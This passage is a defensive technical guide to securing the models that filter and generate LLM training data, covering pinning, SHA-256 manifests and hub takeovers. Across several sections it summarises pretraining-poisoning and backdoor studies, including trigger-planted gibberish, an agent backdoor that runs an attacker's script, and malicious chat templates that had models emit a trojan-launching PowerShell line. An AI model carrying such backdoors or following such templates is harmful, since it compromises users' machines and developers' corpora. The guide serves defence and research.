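# Version pinning, checksums and score records for the models that filter and generate training data

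## What auxiliary data models do, and how a bad one changes a corpus

A large language model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that now runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of that text comes from the web, and there is too much for any team to read, so developers use other models, usually smaller or older than the one they are training, to do much of the selection and to write part of the corpus. An auxiliary data model is any model that selects, labels or writes training data for another model. It may be a filter, a judge or a generator. A filter is a classifier that scores documents, combined with a threshold for keeping them. A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to rate or label text, often to produce training labels for a filter that takes less compute to run. A generator writes or rewrites text for the corpus.

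Developers often download these models from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that hosts model files in versioned repositories. If a file there changes, or if it was malicious when its publisher first released it, the corpus changes too, and the pipeline usually keeps running without an error. Version pinning, checksums and score records help developers notice such a change early or, if they miss it, work out later which documents it affected.

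### A web page on its way into the corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents one pipeline in enough detail to follow a single page through it. Suppose the page explains how to adjust the gears on a bicycle, and has a menu, some advertisements and a few reader comments. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds it as raw HTML. A program extracts the text from the markup. Simple rules then discard the page if its address is on a blocklist, if it is very short or very long, or if it has too many symbols, too much repetition or stock spam phrases. A language classifier then decides whether the text is English. This small, easily overlooked file is an auxiliary data model, and an English page that it mislabels is discarded. Together these steps cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

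Deduplication comes next, because the archive often holds many copies of the same page. To find exact copies, the pipeline computes a digest, or checksum, for each text, which is a short value calculated from its bytes. In practice the digest changes whenever the bytes do, so two texts with the same digest are copies. The usual method is SHA-256, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, used to reduce 184.9 billion web documents to 41.4 billion for a corpus at the Chinese company Meituan. The same calculation can be used to check a model file. After removing exact copies, the Olmo 3 pipeline also removes near-copies and long repeated passages, which leaves 9.7 billion documents.

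If the bicycle page has survived, two more classifiers, both available on Hugging Face, now give it a topic label and a quality score. The quality classifier was trained with collections of explanations and chats as examples of good text and a sample of web pages as examples of bad text. The pipeline sorts pages into 24 topics and ranks the pages of each topic in 20 tiers. The developer then makes the final selection, called the training mix, and sets its proportions of web text, code, scientific papers and other sources. The quality score determines both whether a page enters the mix and how many times it appears there. On an example curve in the Olmo 3 report, the bottom 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times each.

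Other pipelines order the stages differently. Li and colleagues apply their quality model before they remove near-duplicates, so scores exist for many documents that never reach the corpus.

A threshold is meaningful only for the version of the filter it was chosen for. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, gives a threshold of 0.03311014 for one public classifier, which kept about 65.6% of the team's web text. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational content, a threshold of 3 kept 5.8% and a threshold of 2 kept 20.3%. If a new version of that classifier scored every page one point higher, the share kept at a threshold of 3 would rise from 5.8% to 20.3% with no change to the pipeline code.

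The FineWeb-Edu scores originate with a judge model. As Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) explain in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, rated a sample of pages, and a classifier with 110 million parameters learned to reproduce the ratings. Running the judge on every page would cost too much. The classifier takes in only 512 tokens at a time, so the end of a long page doesn't affect its score unless the pipeline splits long documents. Li and colleagues similarly used GPT-4o to label 500,000 documents, then trained a filter with 300 million parameters on those labels to score tens of billions of documents. A judge's errors can therefore affect documents it never processed. Some judges also work directly on the corpus, as in *Olmo 3*, where two versions of Google's Gemma 3 checked academic PDFs for personal data.

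### A synthetic document on its way into the corpus

A synthetic document often starts from a page like the one about bicycles. The pipeline puts the page's text into a prompt, and a generator writes a new version. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used one set of prompts to produce clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia and another to produce question-and-answer conversations. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), researchers at Hugging Face and the University of Sheffield compared further formats, including tables, maths problems and tutorials, and published 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. They found no added benefit from generators above one billion parameters. Using a small generator keeps costs down, and it also means that one small downloaded file may produce a large part of a corpus.

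The output passes through whatever checks the developer has set up and joins the training mix, often alongside unmodified web text. Its wording may not reveal which page, prompt and generator produced it. Provenance is the record of where a document, score or model came from and what happened to it on the way. For the original bicycle page, a web address and a crawl date provide much of this record. For the rewritten page, the developer also needs to record the prompt and the generator's exact version.

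### What a bad model does to the corpus

A bad filter can keep harmful text that a good one would have removed. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz and colleagues crafted texts that plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, and a public quality classifier from NVIDIA marked every one as low quality. The researchers had not tried to disguise the texts, so the result makes the classifier look better than it is. Even so, an attacker who replaced it with a classifier that passes everything would have removed a real barrier.

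The barrier is lower for ordinary-looking text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting short texts in the comment sections of web pages and ran the results through the filters behind Olmo 3. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived extraction and 5.5% of those survived the filters, so the overall chance of planted text getting through was about 0.13% per crawled page. The quality filter passed 47.1% of the pages that reached it, so disabling it would roughly double the amount of planted text that gets through. A filter built to favour the attacker's text could do more damage in a pipeline like Olmo 3's, which also makes extra copies of top-scoring text.

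Dropping good text is the opposite error, and it is harder to notice because nobody sees what is missing. Li and colleagues found that a common rule against pages with too few alphabetic characters was discarding pages full of mathematical formulas. The usual set of rules would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents, while their revised set kept 34.2 billion. This was an unintentional error in rules rather than in a model, but someone could deliberately build a filter that drops good text on any subject they choose.

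A bad generator can insert a false claim or leave out a warning, and the text will still read well. Even a generator that has not been tampered with passes on some of the flaws in its input. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors, describes a further problem that reading the output cannot rule out. A model can transmit a trait through text unrelated to that trait, provided that the model trained on the text comes from the same base model.

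### How a model comes to be bad

The file may change at its source. Code can specify a revision, which is one state of a hub repository, by a branch, a tag or a commit identifier, but only a commit identifier always refers to the same revision. Code that loads the main branch gets whatever is there that day, whether the publisher has uploaded an improvement or an attacker has taken over the repository's name. The file may also change inside the developer's own systems, if an employee or an intruder overwrites the stored copy. Even if the file never changes, its publisher may have built the model to misbehave from the first release. The model or the code around it may also have an unintentional bug.

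Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two attacks on filters, and a checksum can detect only the first. In an "algorithm swap" attack, the attacker replaces a legitimate filter with a less accurate one. The replacement has a different digest, so a comparison exposes it if somebody recorded the digest of the right file beforehand. In an "algorithm degradation" attack, the attacker interferes while the filter is still in development, for instance by corrupting its training data. The makers then release the degraded filter themselves, so its digest is correct.

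An unintended flaw in a filter can look much the same from outside as tampering. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions with three public filters. At a threshold of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages that had scored 2 or lower passed after the rewrite. The judge was partly at fault. On 100 pages, it gave scores that averaged 0.77 points higher than those of human annotators. The researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. Nobody had tampered with anything, and every checksum would match, but an attacker who knew of the flaw could exploit it by writing in that style.

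### Why a few documents matter

A small number of bad documents in a very large corpus can be enough to teach a model some hidden behaviours. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document joined the opening of an ordinary text to a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that the model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the models with 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the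 training tokens.

Filters have difficulty stopping an attack that needs only 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne point out that even an extraordinarily accurate filter leaves a gap. A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents still lets 250 through if 250,000 reach it. At the 0.13% survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an outsider would have to target about 190,000 web pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which automated commenting could do. Someone who controls the generator doesn't need that many attempts, because the generator can write the 250 documents itself. If they are mixed with 100 million clean ones, a random check of 10,000 outputs has only about a 2.5% chance of including even one.

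The result has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They tested two behaviours, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, the second by resuming the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. Both are simple enough to measure before any further training. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiments, continued training on clean text weakened it. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards.

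Later work suggests that the figure of 250 does not carry over to more complex behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters as agents that operate a computer's command line, and tried to plant a backdoor that makes the agent download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the first stage of training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the figure was 20%, and it averaged 92.7% with a different trigger, an ordinary-looking file path. Larger models were more susceptible. On standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones.

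Planted behaviours also vary in how well they survive further training. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one brand over another, and in their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), instruction training reduced the shift from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour, and none of these experiments went beyond 13 billion parameters. A prudent pipeline builder would assume that a few hundred documents can matter in the simplest cases and that benchmarks may not show the effect.

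### Four questions about a model file

If tests of the finished model can miss the damage, a developer needs evidence from the pipeline itself. Pinning establishes which version the code requested by naming an exact, unchangeable revision in the code. To check which bytes arrived, the developer compares the digest of each file with a manifest, a list of all the model's files and their digests. Confirming who published the files takes a signature, a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make. A score record shows which version scored a document. It holds the document's identifier, its raw score and the identifier of the scoring run, meaning one execution of a fixed model, code and configuration over a set of documents. For synthetic text, the developer needs to know which version wrote it.

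A filter that its publisher built to misbehave can still have a pinned revision, matching digests, a valid signature and complete score records, because none of these shows whether the model behaves well. The score records become useful once someone has discovered the fault by other means and needs to know which documents the filter scored.

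## Pinning a model to one exact revision

Code that uses a model from Hugging Face usually identifies it by owner and model name, as in HuggingFaceFW/fineweb-edu-classifier. This name refers to a Git repository, a folder of files with a history of the changes to them. Each saved state of the folder is a commit. Git gives every commit an identifier of 40 hexadecimal characters, computed from the files, the commit message and the previous commit's identifier. Branches and tags are named pointers to commits. A branch, such as "main", moves forward each time the owner adds a commit. A tag, such as "v1.0.0", normally stays on one commit, but the owner can delete it and recreate it on another.

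### How a name becomes files

The download library must identify one commit before it can fetch any files. According to *Hub Local Cache*, Hugging Face's specification for how the library stores files on disk, if the code gives a revision of 40 hexadecimal characters, the library uses it directly as the commit. If the code gives a branch or tag, the library looks up the commit it currently points to. If the code gives no revision, the library takes the latest version of the main branch, according to Hugging Face's download guide. The library then stores the files in a folder named after the commit.

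Code that specifies no revision, or specifies "main" or a tag, relies on a pointer that the owner can move, so the same line may download different files tomorrow. Git computes a commit identifier from the contents, so changing a file produces a new identifier, and the old one still refers to the old files. The identifier must be complete, because the cache treats the seven-character version shown on the hub's web pages as the name of a branch or tag.

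Each machine does this lookup separately. A scoring run over billions of documents may use hundreds of machines that start hours apart, and if the owner updates the model in between, the run mixes scores from two versions.

Most changes to a repository are harmless. By mid-2024, Hugging Face's *fineweb-edu-classifier* had 18 commits. The latest ones corrected the example code and a script, about a month after the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) were uploaded. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) compared 17 weekly snapshots of the public models on Hugging Face and found that about one in ten changed over that time.

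Some updates change what a model returns. *GlotLID*, an open-source language identifier with more than 2,000 labels, has had three versions. Its file model.bin always contains the newest. Version 3 dropped the labels for macrolanguages, which group several related languages under one code. A pipeline that selected pages by one of those codes would keep no pages after the update, and no error would appear.

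### The same load, unpinned and pinned

Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the model card for the filter of that name, gives an example with no revision. With the owner's current name, it amounts to this:

```python
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, AutoModelForSequenceClassification

repo = "HuggingFaceFW/fineweb-edu-classifier"

tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(repo)
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(repo)
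```

The pinned form differs by one argument in each call:

```python
commit = "..."  # the full 40-character commit identifier

tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(repo, revision=commit)
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(repo, revision=commit)
```

A team that has been loading the model unpinned can often find out which commit it has been using. According to a reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, Transformers, the library in the example, works out the exact commit during loading and keeps it as `_commit_hash`. Each machine's cache also has a folder for every commit downloaded. The team should first pin the model to the commit already in use rather than the newest one, so that pinning does not change the scores.

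### How many projects pin their models

In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel found 1,668 repositories that used Hugging Face libraries among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub. They rated 1,618 of these (97%) unsafe, 48 partially safe and 2 safe. They counted tags, branch names and missing revisions as unsafe. The survey's headline figure of 99% appears to include the partially safe projects.

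The researchers used static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. This method cannot show whether a line ever runs outside a test or tutorial, or whether any of the models ever changed. It may miss a revision set in a configuration file, and it cannot detect protection outside the code, such as running a job without internet access and loading everything from an internal copy. The share of projects that are truly exposed is therefore probably below 97%, although these exceptions are unlikely to account for most of the 1,618. The scan may also miss some exposed projects, since a project can pin every download that the scan checks and still leave other parts of a model unpinned. The sample consists of popular projects of every kind, so it is weak evidence about the private pipelines of large developers.

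Hinds and Kammel also wrote a check, *B615*, for Bandit, an open-source scanner that finds security faults in Python code. Bandit has included it since version 1.8.6. The check flags calls to the usual Hugging Face download functions when they have no revision, or when the revision is "main", a tag or a pull request (a proposed change to a repository). Each finding has medium severity and high confidence. A developer can run `bandit -r your_codebase/` on every change to the pipeline and refuse to merge code that produces a finding. The check covers only Python calls to particular functions, so it does not catch model downloads in shell scripts or files fetched from a plain web address.

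### When an outsider takes over the name

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how an attacker can replace a model without breaking into its owner's account. When an owner deletes an account on Hugging Face, the name becomes available again. Anyone can then register it, create a repository with the old model's name and upload different files.

If the owner deletes the account without moving the model, requests for it fail until an attacker registers the old name, so users have a chance to notice. They get no such warning after a transfer. Suppose a company buys a smaller one, moves the smaller company's models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working. If an attacker then registers the old name, the attacker's repository takes precedence over the redirect, and the code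 starts loading from it without interruption.

The researchers tried the attack on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI still listed some Hugging Face models whose owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model that would open a connection back to their own servers, and deployed it through Vertex AI, which gave them access to the container where the model ran. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under account names that anyone could register. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and now blocks their deployment.

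GitHub partly defends against the same problem on its own site. According to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*, it permanently retires the old combination of owner and repository name if, for example, people cloned the repository more than 100 times in the week before the name change. A stranger can still take the old names of less popular repositories.

A pin would have stopped the substitution. The attacker's repository does not contain the original commit, so a request for that commit fails with an error. An attacker who had kept a copy of the original repository could upload its history with the same commit identifiers, but a pinned load would then deliver the original files. A developer who sees the error could still load the attacker's files by pinning the newest commit under the same name. A pin also does not protect someone who first finds the model after the takeover, or who deploys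 it by name from a cloud catalogue that offers no choice of revision.

Saraf and Balassiano used their access to run code, which a security team might detect. An attacker who wanted to alter a training corpus could more discreetly upload a classifier that runs normally and returns plausible scores.

### When the owner changes the model later

In the Mir2k case of November 2026, the attacker owned the repositories from the start. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, two of them from an account named Mir2k. Both held models in GGUF, a format that packs a model into a single file for use on a local computer. Software that loads a GGUF file reads only the parts listed in the file's header. Mir2k had added a Windows trojan after the last of those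 parts, where it had no effect on the model's answers.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November. The chat templates were still clean then, according to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026). On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates instructed the model to begin every reply with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. Pasting that line into PowerShell would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The first version worked only if the model file was at a fixed place in the Downloads folder, while the second searched the user's whole profile. By 27 November, the two models had been downloaded 1,946 times in total, probably including repeat downloads by the same people.

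A developer who had pinned either model before 26 November would have kept its clean template, and the model would not have printed the command. The trojan would still have been in the file, because it was there from the first upload. A developer who first downloaded and pinned the model on 27 November would have locked in the malicious template. Pinning protects only against later changes, so developers still have to examine the version they pin.

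A generator with a malicious template could damage a corpus without any trojan. The pipeline passes every prompt through the template, so one added instruction could slant all the synthetic text while the weights stay unchanged. The risk extends beyond GGUF because, as Düzgün notes, models in other common formats have the same kind of template in a separate file, often the tokenizer's configuration file.

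### Incomplete pins

A revision applies only to the call that includes it. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, loads in a separate call. If that call has no revision, an update can change how the tokenizer splits text, and therefore the scores, even though the model's weights stay the same. The chat template may change in the same way.

Some repositories also include Python files that define the model, and an entry named `auto_map` in the configuration file points to them. These files run on the developer's machine if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model whose Python files stole credentials before the library had read any weights. The entry can also point to a second repository, which the model's revision does not cover. Transformers has a separate argument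 for that repository's revision, `code_revision`, which defaults to "main". Where possible, it is safer to choose a model that needs no custom code, or to review the code once and copy it into the pipeline.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger base model. Its repository names the base model but does not contain it, so if the developer pins only the adapter, most of the weights can still change. The developer should load the base model in a separate call with its own pinned revision, then attach the adapter. Chen and colleagues point out that deleting a base model can also break the adapters that depend on it.

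Developers often use a quantized copy of a model, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The copy may come from someone other than the original publisher, and it usually has its own repository and commits. Pinning the copy fixes its contents but doesn't show which version of the original it came from or whether the person who converted it changed anything else. One of the Mir2k repositories had a name that presented it as a conversion of a Qwen model. Owners' declarations often don't settle where a model came from. In a sample of 378 popular text-generation models, Chen and colleagues found that declarations covered only 69% of the actual links between models and the models they came from. They also found that low-bit quantization tended to make models hallucinate more, so a quantized judge or generator is not a straightforward substitute for the original. A developer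 who converts a pinned original in-house and records the version of the conversion tool avoids the uncertainty about origin.

A file at a plain web address has no revision to pin. fastText's *Language identification* offers lid.176.bin, a classifier for 176 languages, as a 126 MB download from the project's website. Text, a library for the Elixir programming language, fetches the same file from fastText's download server. Whoever controls the server could put a different file at that address. A developer can keep a copy and check its digest before each use. Another option is to pin a commit of *fasttext-language-id*, a Hugging Face repository into which julien-c imported the file, but the developer should first confirm that this copy matches the original.

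Some download tools do not support commits. In version 2 of Swift, a toolkit for training models, the download function's revision setting accepted only branch and tag names.

### Downloads inside a pipeline library

An installed package can also load a model without pinning it. NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's open-source library for preparing training data, has a class that runs the FineWeb-Edu classifier across many machines. NVIDIA documents 12 settings for the class, including the batch size, output field names and cache folder, but none for a revision, so a developer cannot choose a commit through it. The load follows the main branch unless the library fixes a commit internally, which a developer should check in the installed version. Running Bandit on the developer's own code would not reveal the unpinned load, because the call to the hub is in the library's code.

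A developer may be able to work around the problem through the cache, which records the commit for "main" in a one-line text file. The developer can download the chosen commit in advance, write its identifier into that file and run the job offline. A load that asks for "main" should then find the chosen commit. Changing the library's code to pass a revision is cleaner, but the developer has to repeat the change after every library update.

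### When the pinned commit disappears

An owner cannot point a commit identifier at a different commit but can delete the commit. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 6,190 model deletions a week on Hugging Face in 2025, compared with 27,311 additions. Owners can also make a repository private. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, other users then see an error message that the repository does not exist.

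A pinned commit can disappear even while the model stays online. To free up storage, an owner can compress the model's whole history into a single commit, which Hugging Face calls a super-squash. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* warns that this is irreversible and removes the earlier versions of large files. A request for the pinned commit then fails, even if the current weights are identical, because they now belong to a new commit. Owners can also delete individual large files. They can delete the reference that keeps a pull request's commits available too, so a commit that exists only in a pull request is a poor choice for a pin.

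A failed load is better than a silent substitution, but it can halt a pipeline, and it leaves the developer unable to rerun the old model to check its scores. An internal mirror, a copy of the repository in storage that the developer controls, prevents both problems. The copy should include every file at the pinned commit, along with the original name and commit identifier. Filters need little storage, as the weights of the FineWeb-Edu classifier take up only 438 MB. Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying the files before copying them. If production jobs can reach only the mirror, any unpinned download an engineer adds will fail in testing.

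A mirror also makes the pipeline less dependent on the security of the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder gained access in July 2026 to some internal datasets and to credentials for several of the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. An intruder who controlled the hub's storage might be able to serve altered files for a correct commit identifier, but developers with a mirror could compare those files with a copy made before the breach.

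Keeping a private copy also has a drawback, because the copy remains when the original is withdrawn. Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories by 29 November 2026, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that day that one of the other three models was still available from Ollama, another site that distributes models. The file's SHA-256 digest matched the one in Düzgün's analysis. An internal mirror could likewise keep a withdrawn model in use, so somebody has to watch the original repositories and investigate when one disappears. Developers cannot pin the files of a hosted model or mirror it, because they can reach it only through a provider's interface.

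### Updating a pin

A developer should treat a new version of an auxiliary data model as a change to the corpus and test it accordingly. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Compare the files in the old and new commits. In the cache, a file that has not changed points to the same stored copy in both, so this takes little time. If only the documentation differs, keep the old pin.
2. Read every change to configuration files, chat templates and code, and scan new weight files for hidden content.
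3. Copy the new version into the mirror beside the old one.
4. Run both versions on the same sample of documents. For a filter, compare the share that passes the threshold, overall and by topic, and read some of the documents for which the decision changed. For a generator, compare the outputs from the same prompts.
5. Choose a new threshold if the scores have shifted.
6. Update the pins for the weights, tokenizer, custom code and base model together, and have a second person approve the change.
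7. Start a new scoring run, and keep the old version for as long as the corpus contains documents that it selected or wrote.

Waiting before adopting new files adds some protection. In the Mir2k case, a week would have been enough, because Düzgün published the findings five days after the first upload and Hugging Face disabled the repositories soon afterwards. The delay helps only if someone examines the files in the meantime, which is more likely for a popular model. The wait should start from the commit date, since an attacker can add a malicious change to a repository that has been harmless for years.

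The main argument against pinning is that fixes no longer arrive automatically. GlotLID's maintainers removed noisy and mislabelled training data in later versions, and a pipeline pinned to the first version would keep making errors that they have since corrected. Delayed updates can also be dangerous for the libraries that load a model and any custom code in its repository, because attackers exploit known faults in old software. Developers should install security updates for this code promptly and check that the scores remain the same.

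Automatic updates are much less useful for a filter's weights. If a correction arrives halfway through a scoring run, the first half of the corpus keeps the old error unless the developer scores it again. An error that is the same throughout the corpus is easier to measure and correct. It therefore makes sense to check for new versions before each corpus build, and between builds only when someone reports a serious fault. A pipeline with a dozen auxiliary models needs a named person to do this regularly, or the pins will become outdated.

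## Checking files with checksums and signatures

A pinned revision determines which files the code requests, but the files on a worker's disk may still differ from the ones the developer reviewed. A download may stop early, someone may overwrite a stored copy, or a compromised server may send different files.

A developer can check whether a file has changed since it was reviewed by comparing its SHA-256 digest with the one from that review. SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, which most tools print as 64 hexadecimal characters. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, and finding a pair by brute force would take around 2^128 attempts. If the digests match, the developer can treat the file as unchanged.

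A checksum mismatch shows that the files differ from the recorded version, but not how. The digest changes completely whether someone has corrected a typo in the README or replaced the weights, so a person has to find out what happened.

### What a commit identifier already covers

Git hashes each file, then makes a list, called a tree, of the names and hashes in each folder and hashes that list. The commit contains the hash of the top folder's tree, and the commit identifier is the hash of the commit. Changing one file therefore changes the hash of every folder above it and the commit identifier.

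Model weights are too large to store directly in Git, so each large file is kept in a separate store and the repository contains a small pointer file in its place. In Git LFS, Git's extension for large files, the pointer records the format version and the large file's SHA-256 digest and size, according to *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026).

Hugging Face's *Xet* describes the newer storage system, Xet, that the hub now uses instead of Git LFS, which it relied on for years and still supports. Xet became the default for new users and organizations in May 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025). The Git repository still holds pointer files. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* explains that a Xet pointer contains everything in a Git LFS pointer, plus a hash that Xet uses to find the file in its own storage. Developers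 who copy a digest from a pointer should take the one labelled SHA-256, because ordinary checksum tools will not reproduce the Xet hash.

The commit identifier also covers the weights, because the pointer contains their SHA-256 digest. If an attacker replaces the weights but not the pointer, the new file does not match that digest. If the attacker changes the pointer too, the commit identifier no longer matches the commit's contents.

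None of this helps unless a program recalculates the hashes. Git does this when it clones a repository, and Git LFS does it for the large files. The usual Python library downloads individual files over the web and does not rebuild the chain up to the commit. According to Hugging Face's cache specification, the library names each cached file after its etag, a label that the server supplies. The etag is a 40-character SHA-1 hash for small files and a SHA-256 digest for large ones, but an altered file could still sit in the cache under the correct name.

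### Checking a download against the hub

Hugging Face's command-line tool includes a command that does recalculate the hashes:

```bash
hf cache verify OWNER/MODEL --revision COMMIT \
  --fail-on-missing-files --fail-on-extra-files
```

Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a command that compares local files, in the cache or in an ordinary folder, with their checksums on the hub. If any differ, the command lists them and exits with an error code, which a script can use to stop the job. If no revision is specified, the command checks the main branch.

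The last two options matter because missing and extra files otherwise produce only a warning. If a folder contains weights in both the older `pytorch_model.bin` format and the newer `model.safetensors` format, Transformers normally loads the newer one. An intruder could therefore replace the model by adding a safetensors file, and every original file would still match its checksum.

The command helps find damaged downloads and local changes, but its reference values come from the same hub as the files, and it needs a connection to a repository that is still online. A developer who keeps a separate SHA-256 digest for each file can check the model offline, even after the owner has deleted it from the hub. If the owner squashes the repository's history, the commit identifier changes but the digest of the weights does not, so the developer can still recognize the file under its new commit.

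Separate digests also cover files that have no commit, such as fastText's lid.176.bin at its plain web address and anything in a Hugging Face bucket. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* describes this storage as "non-versioned and mutable".

A smaller reason is that Git usually hashes small files with the older SHA-1 method. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker has to prepare both files, and so can't forge a match for someone else's configuration file. Current versions of Git also detect the known form of the attack. The practical risk is small, but a SHA-256 digest removes it with almost no extra work.

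### Building and using a manifest

The review and the manifest have to cover the same copy of the files. If an engineer reads one download and computes the digests from another, the digests may not match the files the engineer reviewed.

1. Download the pinned commit into an empty folder and delete whatever the tools have added. Hugging Face's downloader creates a `.cache/huggingface` folder for its own metadata, and a Git clone contains a `.git` folder. Check the size of the weights too, because a clone made without Git LFS contains only the pointers.
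2. Review this copy. Read the configuration, templates and code, and run the model on a sample of documents.
3. Compute the SHA-256 digest of every file and write it into the manifest with the file's path.
4. Store the manifest apart from the model, preferably in the repository for the pipeline's code, next to the pinned commit. Nobody who can overwrite the model files should be able to change the manifest alone.
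5. On each worker, copy the files to local disk, recompute the digests there and compare them with the manifest before the model loads.
6. If anything differs, stop the worker before it writes a score, and keep the files for investigation.

It is safest to list every file in the folder, since many small files affect the output:

| File | What it controls | Possible effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
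| Weights, including any adapter and its base model | The model's calculations | Different scores or text |
| Tokenizer files | How text becomes tokens, and often the maximum length | Shifted scores, or a filter that reads less of each page |
| `config.json` | The model's structure and the names of its labels | Reversed or swapped labels |
| Chat template | The text around each prompt | An added instruction in every request |
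| `generation_config.json` | Default settings for sampling text | More repetitive or more erratic synthetic text |
| Python files | Any custom code | Anything the worker has permission to do |

An attacker may not need weights. In November 2026, the account behind the fake Llama model published another malicious model, this one without weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it, according to ThreatRoundup. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day.

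A judge's prompt and a filter's threshold also affect the result, but they are usually kept in the pipeline's code, where version control tracks them.

A short Python program is enough for steps 3 and 5. It requires Python 3.11 or later. It does not look inside linked folders, so the copy should not contain any.

```python
import hashlib, json
from pathlib import Path

def digests(folder):
    root, found = Path(folder), {}
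    for path in root.rglob("*"):
        if path.is_file():
            with path.open("rb") as f:
                digest = hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256").hexdigest()
            found[path.relative_to(root).as_posix()] = digest
    return found

def check(folder, manifest_file):
    expected = json.loads(Path(manifest_file).read_text())
    found = digests(folder)
    bad = sorted(p for p in expected.keys() | found.keys()
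                 if expected.get(p) != found.get(p))
    if bad:
        raise SystemExit(f"Files differ from the manifest: {bad}")
```

The developer saves the output of `digests` as a JSON file after the review, and each worker calls `check` before it loads the model. The comparison detects changed, missing and extra files. The common command `sha256sum --check` only checks the files on its list, so it would miss the added safetensors file described above.

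Every worker should check its copy of the model, not just the machine that first downloads it. If 500 workers split 10 billion documents evenly, a single worker with an old or altered copy of the filter scores 20 million of them. Each worker should check the local copy that it loads. If it computes the digests on a shared drive and loads the model from there a minute later, someone could replace a file in between.

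Checking a file's hash takes little time. A recent processor with built-in support for SHA-256 can hash about a gigabyte per second, so the 438 MB FineWeb-Edu classifier takes about half a second. A judge with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 140 GB and takes a little over two minutes. This adds little to a job that runs for hours, and a worker can hash several files in parallel.

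False alarms are a bigger problem in practice. Loading a model and saving it again with Transformers can write a new library version into `config.json`, and some Git settings convert line endings on Windows. Both change the digest without changing the model. After a few false alarms, engineers may get used to regenerating the manifest whenever the check fails, which makes the check useless. A change to the manifest should need the same approval as a change to the pinned revision. For the same reason, a worker should not respond to a mismatch by downloading the model again and continuing.

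The check also depends on the worker being secure. An intruder with full control of the machine can switch off the check or alter the model in memory after it has loaded.

### When the weights match but the filter runs backwards

Consider a filter with two outputs, which add up to 1. Its `config.json` gives them names:

```json
"id2label": {"0": "drop", "1": "keep"}
```

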